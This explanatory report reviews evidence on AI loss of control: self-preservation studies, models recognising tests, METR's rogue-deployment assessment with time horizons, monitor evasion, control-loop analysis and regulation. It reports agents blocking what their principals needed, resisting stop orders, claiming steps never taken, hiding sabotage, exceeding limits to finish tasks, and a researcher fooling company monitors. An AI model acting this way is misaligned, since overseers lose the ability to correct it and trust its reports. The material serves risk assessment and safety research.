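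So agents sometimes act to protect themselves, but much of what looks like self-preservation protects a task or other people, and the remedies differ. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, it blocked the outcome its principal needed in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. That change greatly reduced the cases in which agents mentioned their own fate, but not those in which they mentioned the task. The task-related cases became rarer when the work was less likely to fail without the agent, or when the agent had less freedom over how to do it.

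The study also shows why researchers need to check what agents do as well as what they say. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step its principal needed but never took it. In another 9%, it claimed to have taken a step it had not.

### Contrived scenes and models that recognise them

Critics object that scenes like the blackmail story are contrived. Few companies would give an agent evidence of an affair an hour before shutting it down, and a scene that leaves only one way to protect a goal encourages the agent to take it. A model trained on stories may just be completing the plot. The objection applies most strongly to the 2025 study. In the newer scenes, agents could usually refuse openly, and some did. The coding recordings contain little drama, yet some agents still kept working after a confirmed order to stop. This happened much less often than misbehavior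 in the more dramatic tests, which suggests that the drama does raise the rates.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, also found that a test's realism affects how safe agents appear. They ranked 12 models on each of four safety tests. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The tests covered different risks, so perfect agreement was unlikely, but a good score on one test is a poor guide to the others.

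Models can often tell when someone is testing them, which complicates these tests. Research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that leading models, when asked, distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. Artificially changing a model's awareness of testing changes its behaviour, but the size and direction of the change vary between models. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its reasoning for the word "test" can miss this awareness.

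The results could be misleading if a model recognises the test. It might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as two Claude models may have done in Anthropic's simulated repeats of its incidents. In the sabotage scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show anything. In Zhang's study, telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers saved called almost every episode a test and still showed self-preservation.

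Building tests from real work can reduce the problem. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each of their recordings was to be a test. After the request to stop, the estimates averaged 0.79 for the SWE-chat sessions and about 0.95 and 0.98 for the two standard coding tests. Records of ordinary use averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat sessions looked no more like tests than real work did. The agents may still notice clues that the other models missed.

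### How good the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues, whose review of 19 studies appeared in October 2026, judged the quality of the evidence instead of counting how often agents misbehaved. They matched the studies to eight properties that might help an AI system escape control, and asked three questions about each match:

- **Construct validity.** Does the test measure the property it is supposed to measure?
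- **Content validity.** Does it cover all the important parts of that property?
- **External validity.** Would the result hold outside the test?

Three of the authors independently answered each question with "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority answer became the score. A single "insufficient" score makes the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, two or three "reasonable" scores make the property "highly plausible", and mostly "caution" scores make it "weakly plausible". If the study found evidence against the property, the last two labels become "highly implausible" and "weakly implausible".

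The ratings of Anthropic's 2025 study show how the rule works. For self-preservation, all three raters answered "caution" to all three questions, so the result was "weakly plausible". The raters' concerns included that models sometimes reasoned about their value to the company instead of their own survival, and that the harmful action was the only way to protect the goal. For *agency*, the ability to plan and act alone, construct validity was "reasonable" and the other two scores were "caution". One "reasonable" isn't enough to change the label, so the result was again "weakly plausible".

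For strategic deception, the raters disagreed completely about construct validity, giving one answer of each kind. They settled on "caution", which again led to "weakly plausible". If they had settled on "insufficient", the same study would have counted as "speculative". This was the only one of 75 scores on which all three differed, but it shows how much a label can depend on one judgement. The authors therefore also worked out what stricter and more lenient raters might have concluded:

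| Property | Studies | Judgement | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (an aim that worked only in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
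| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues rate the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The rating is based only on how good the evidence is and which way it points, so it is not a probability. A study in which models tampered with their own rewards in fewer than 1% of runs received the same label as the blackmail study, where Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate exceeded 50% in some runs. A flawless study of a rare behaviour could receive a stronger label than a flawed study of a common one. Uuk and colleagues also don't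 calculate how the eight properties would combine, because nobody knows whether a system with all of them would escape control.

The review labels autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep the copies running, "speculative" because the two studies of it, both fairly sound, disagreed. Pan and colleagues found evidence that models could do it, while Black and colleagues found that models fell short on the skills it requires. Each study had one "reasonable" score and two of "caution", so neither outweighed the other. Neither study tested whether a system could keep replicating without help while obtaining computers and avoiding detection. Elsewhere in the review, "speculative" can instead mean that a study had a serious flaw.

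The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so its labels are a poor guide to current models. Some of its criticisms also apply less to newer work. Zhang's matched scenes help separate self-preservation from concern for the task, and SWE-chat brings tests closer to ordinary use. The review's judgement on situational awareness seems the most likely to change, since newer models often remark that they are in a test. But a model that called everything a test would be right in every staged scene, so researchers also need to check its answers during real work, where the same answer would be dangerously wrong.

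External validity will be harder to improve. None of the 19 studies scored "reasonable" on it, and Uuk and colleagues point out that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to release an agent onto the internet to find out whether it can be recaptured.

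## How the risk of losing control is assessed

Assessors can't safely run a fully realistic test, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as past incidents, staged tests and the ways companies use and monitor their agents. The broadest assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and asked whether those agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause a particular kind of harm.

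An assessor can argue that a system is safe by showing that it lacks the means, the motive or the opportunity to escape human control, just as a detective can rule out a suspect who lacks any one of these. For example, an agent that can't keep a copy of itself running is unlikely to escape, even if nobody is watching it. The argument may not last, though, because a better model that has the missing means can appear within months.

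### Choosing the outcome

An assessment starts with a specific bad outcome, because different outcomes require different evidence. If the shop's owner fears that the coding agent will delete bookings, the assessor should check the backups. If the owner fears that the agent will keep running after the shop has stopped using it, the backups hardly matter, and the assessor needs to know which other computers the agent can reach.

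METR chose to assess the risk of a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A couple of stray agents on an idle server could count as one, so METR also considered how *robust* a deployment could be against the company's security and monitoring. The assessment therefore covers anything from a nuisance to something close to loss of control. It leaves out passive loss of control, in which people come to depend on agents that never disobey.

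METR assessed whole companies because tests before a public release can miss models that staff are already using, or that the company never releases. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was one of these. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing.

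### Means: what the agents could do

METR drew its evidence of means from the companies' own accounts, six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's systems to working out how to mimic sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In a benchmark called MirrorCode, for example, they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's moves.

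A robust rogue deployment would depend heavily on those weaker skills. An agent that is recreating a program can run its version, see where it fails and try again, but an agent hiding from a security team gets little feedback and may be shut down after its first serious mistake.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of means, the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

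To see what a horizon implies for other tasks, suppose that an agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*p* = *H*/(*H* + *t*)

where *H* is its 50% horizon. If *H* is 27 hours, the agent succeeds

- 50% of the time on tasks of 27 hours,
- 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours,
- 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes.

METR fits the steepness of the curve to each agent's results, so the real figures will differ. But even an agent with a horizon of more than a day may be reliable enough for a live payment system only on very short jobs.

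In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly tenfold growth in a year.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were consistently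 too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal multiples of a time horizon don't always represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

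A horizon also applies only to the kind of task that METR tested. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. Even within software and research, real work is messier than a self-contained test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measure with internal data from two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

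METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Time horizons are therefore good evidence that agents can do the technical parts of a rogue deployment, such as finding a security flaw, but much weaker evidence that they could plan one and keep it hidden.

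A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, though people often take it to mean how long the agent can work alone. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon also doesn't measure leeway, which depends on what people allow. The shop could make an agent with a 27-hour horizon ask before every edit, or let one with a five-minute horizon run the live server all night.

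The time horizon also doesn't measure an agent's intent. An agent that respects its limits and one that would tamper with a log to finish its work could have the same horizon. METR checks the runs for cheating and corrects the results, which makes the horizon a better measure of ability but removes the behaviour that would be most informative about intent.

### Motive: whether they might try

To judge the agents' motives, METR collected incidents from developers' published safety documents, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests, in which agents had sometimes cheated. It rated each incident on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and one for what it did to avoid detection. An agent that used a password it had found and then reported doing so would score fairly high on the first scale and low on the second. METR also examined what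 the companies' training rewarded.

The assessment gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which is reasonable because their results may carry over poorly to real use. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it reported no known case of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

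Agents could start a rogue deployment just to finish a task, but they would have little reason to keep hiding once the task was done. It is encouraging that there are no known cases of power-seeking. However, an agent that wanted lasting power would have more reason to hide it than one that only wanted to pass a test, so any collection of incidents might under-represent power-seeking.

### Opportunity: whether they could succeed

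The companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, but the systems varied in quality. To test Anthropic's defences, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

Unlike a person, however, a model generally could not plan such an attack in private. METR concluded from information about the models' design that each company's most capable model needed its chain of thought for long step-by-step reasoning. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR therefore judged that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time.

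This reassurance depends on the chain of thought being accurate enough to be useful. The companies said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which could make it read well without making it more revealing. Even without such training, reasoning can mislead a monitor, as happened with one of Anthropic's when Claude Mythos 5 talked of a simulation. Monitoring also has to be in use, and OpenAI did not monitor reasoning in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

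### What METR concluded

METR judged that the companies' internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

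The July incidents broadly fit this judgement. OpenAI's agents worked together for days without the company's knowledge, but they did not hold out for long once people investigated. The fit is loose because the agents were not a rogue deployment in the ordinary sense. OpenAI had launched them itself, though it had not authorised their cooperation or the attack.

METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its conclusion was bound to become outdated quickly. The assessment was published about two months after it ended. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about half in two months, and about fivefold between mid-March and the end of November. Stealth may not have improved at the same rate, but it would be unsafe to assume that the March conclusion still holds.

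The terms of the exercise also limit what readers can learn from it. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left, perhaps because the findings were unfavourable. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details about themselves, and METR noted this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

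METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers cannot tell from the report which of the four had the weakest monitoring. But the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

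METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. No second assessment of the four companies seems to have appeared by early December, and the assessments METR published in October and November covered only Anthropic.

### Starting from what the agent can reach

It is hard to establish whether an AI system has the means and motive to escape control, and Stix and colleagues propose an approach that largely avoids both questions. They argue that researchers have not agreed on which abilities would let a system escape, what smaller skills make up those abilities, or how much of each would be dangerous. Several modest abilities might also be dangerous in combination. An assessor can still examine a system's circumstances, which people control and which Stix and colleagues divide into three parts.

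The *deployment context* is the job a system does and the place where it does it. A system that transcribes old documents for an army works in a military environment but presents a very different risk from one that helps select targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and, because of complexity or lack of time, is likely to spread before anyone can respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself.

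*Affordances* are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection. *Permissions* here are the authorisations that govern how the system may use those affordances. The assessor asks whether the job needs each affordance, considers every action it could make possible, and then restricts permissions to the minimum. For example, an agent that repairs the checkout needs permission to change the shop's code but not to delete bookings. The assessor should also consider that a very capable system might talk people into giving it more access.

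This approach gives the shop something useful to do immediately, whatever the agent's motives. It doesn't estimate how likely loss of control is, and Stix and colleagues don't try to. It also relies on a complete list of what the agent can reach. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, but a complete list would have had to include that they could leave messages in a store meant for installing software.

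Even a good assessment goes out of date, so Stix and colleagues recommend repeating it at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to bring AI systems wider access and more critical work.

### Examining the control loop

Engineers in other safety-critical industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that concentrates on the people and equipment controlling a system. It belongs to a wider theory of accidents called STAMP, which treats safety as keeping a system within certain limits and accidents as failures of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies STPA to systems that contain AI.

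The analysis begins with the *losses* people want to prevent and the *hazards*, which are system states that could lead to those losses. For the shop, a loss might be that customers arrive to find no booking, and the hazard might be that the agent can change live data while nobody knows it is connected. The analyst then draws the control loop, in which the developer is the controller, the agent is the controlled process, the log is a sensor, and the stop button is an actuator. The developer also has a *process model*, a mental picture of what the agent is doing that may be wrong.

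Next, the analyst looks for ways in which a control action, or the lack of one, could cause a hazard. Suppose the developer fails to stop the agent from deleting live bookings. Several different faults could explain this:

| Part of the loop | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Process model | The developer believes the agent is connected only to the test site |
| Sensor | The log describes the deletion as "removing unused storage" |
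| Actuator | The stop button ends the session but doesn't cancel a command already sent |
| Delay | The log takes a minute to update, and the deletion takes nine seconds |

These faults can occur even when the agent has no bad motive and no part is broken. A stop button that ends the session may be working exactly as its designers intended. The method is good at finding such problems because it examines how the parts work together, whereas an assessor who tested the agent, the log and the button separately might pass all of them. An agent with a bad motive could also exploit the same faults.

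The researchers who adapted the method acknowledge that they analysed only a simple system with one controller, and only while it was operating. They did not fully cover groups of agents, systems that modify themselves, or systems where nobody in particular is in charge. Their framework doesn't address alignment, and they consider it an open question whether it applies to AI with much greater general abilities. The framework would help the shop's developer more than an investigator faced with 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

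### Developers' reports and outside reviewers

In another arrangement, the developer writes its own assessment and an outsider checks it. The developer knows the most about its models but also has the most to gain from a favourable conclusion, so the value of the arrangement depends largely on what the outsider can see and publish. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much this can vary.

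*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer working under such terms can find gaps in the developer's argument but is unlikely to discover evidence that the developer left out.

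Anthropic also gave METR extensive confidential data for a second review, of the section on automated research. Automated research bears on loss of control because agents that help build AI systems may work close to the models and computers that a rogue deployment would need. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A second opinion is most clearly useful in a case like this, where both sides accept the main conclusion but disagree about how close the danger is.

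More access did not let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied the second review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence. Newsroom America reports one finding, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind this finding, and METR adds that the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

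### Legal duties and the international verdict

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. It classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and Stix and colleagues explain that the companies it covers must assess and reduce this risk. The code's definition of loss of control, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, lists possible sources including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider how its models tend to behave as well as what they can do.

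According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an event like the PocketOS deletion would not qualify. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

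The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, concluded that AI systems were not yet capable of causing loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. This is compatible with METR's conclusion about small rogue deployments, because the international report uses "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The international report predates the July incidents and the current generation of models, so it is better evidence about early 2026 than about the end of the year.

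### Assessing an agent with access to live systems

Suppose a software company wants to sell the shop's coding agent to thousands of other businesses and let it publish fixes to their live sites. An assessor might call the bad outcome a *serious violation* and define it as the agent changing or deleting live customer data without authority, or hiding what it has done.

The agent has the means to delete data if its account has permission to do so. The assessor can ask the company to remove that permission, since the agent doesn't need it to publish a repair. To investigate motive, the assessor builds a realistic copy of a shop, gives the agent an expired password and records whether it reports the problem or looks for another way in. Opportunity depends on who would notice a deletion, whether they could reverse it, and whether anyone reads the alerts at weekends. A diagram of the control loop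 might show that a command keeps running after someone presses the stop button.

The company then runs 10,000 tests and finds no serious violations. If the tests represent real use and each run has the same independent probability *p* of a violation, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

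If the true rate of serious violations were above 0.03%, 10,000 tests would produce at least one more than 95% of the time. The true rate could also be zero, since a perfectly safe agent would also produce no violations. But if customers start a million runs a day, a rate of 0.03% means 300 serious violations a day. To lower that upper bound to one a day, the company would need about three million tests without a violation.

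The same arithmetic applies to METR's time horizons. METR estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 tasks in each range of lengths, and 3/300 is 1%. It adds that the tasks would have to be highly diverse and realistic, or they might not include the kind that agents fail at in actual use. Mistakes in the tests would also have to be much rarer than 1%.

The assumption that tests represent real use matters even more for serious violations, which may happen only in unusual circumstances. The same 10,000 clean results can be compatible with far more than 300 violations a day:

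| What the tests were like | Daily violations that the result can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Representative and independent | 300 |
| The grader misses half of all violations | 600 |
| They leave out a situation that arises in 1% of real runs | About 10,300 |
| They repeat 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario | About 30,000 |
| The agent recognises every test and behaves well only in tests | Any number |

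In the third row, the tests don't cover 10,000 of the million daily runs, and the agent could in principle commit a violation in every one. Suppose instead that an expired password turns up in 1% of real runs, and the agent misuses another password in a tenth of those. It would then commit 1,000 violations a day, and tests in which every password works would never reveal this. In the fourth row, the company has really tested only 100 independent situations, so the upper bound is about 3%.

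Adding expired passwords to the tests would help, but the tests can only include obstacles that someone has thought of. The results also describe the agent as it was when the company tested it. A new model, another tool or a change to the standing instructions could alter its behaviour, and the earlier tests would then be much weaker evidence.

Real runs are representative by definition, so the company could start with 1,000 a day, on sites where a 48-hour delay makes deletions reversible, and review every one. At the upper bound of 0.03%, the agent would commit about two violations a week. If it committed none in ten days, the company would have another 10,000 clean results, from the agent's actual work.
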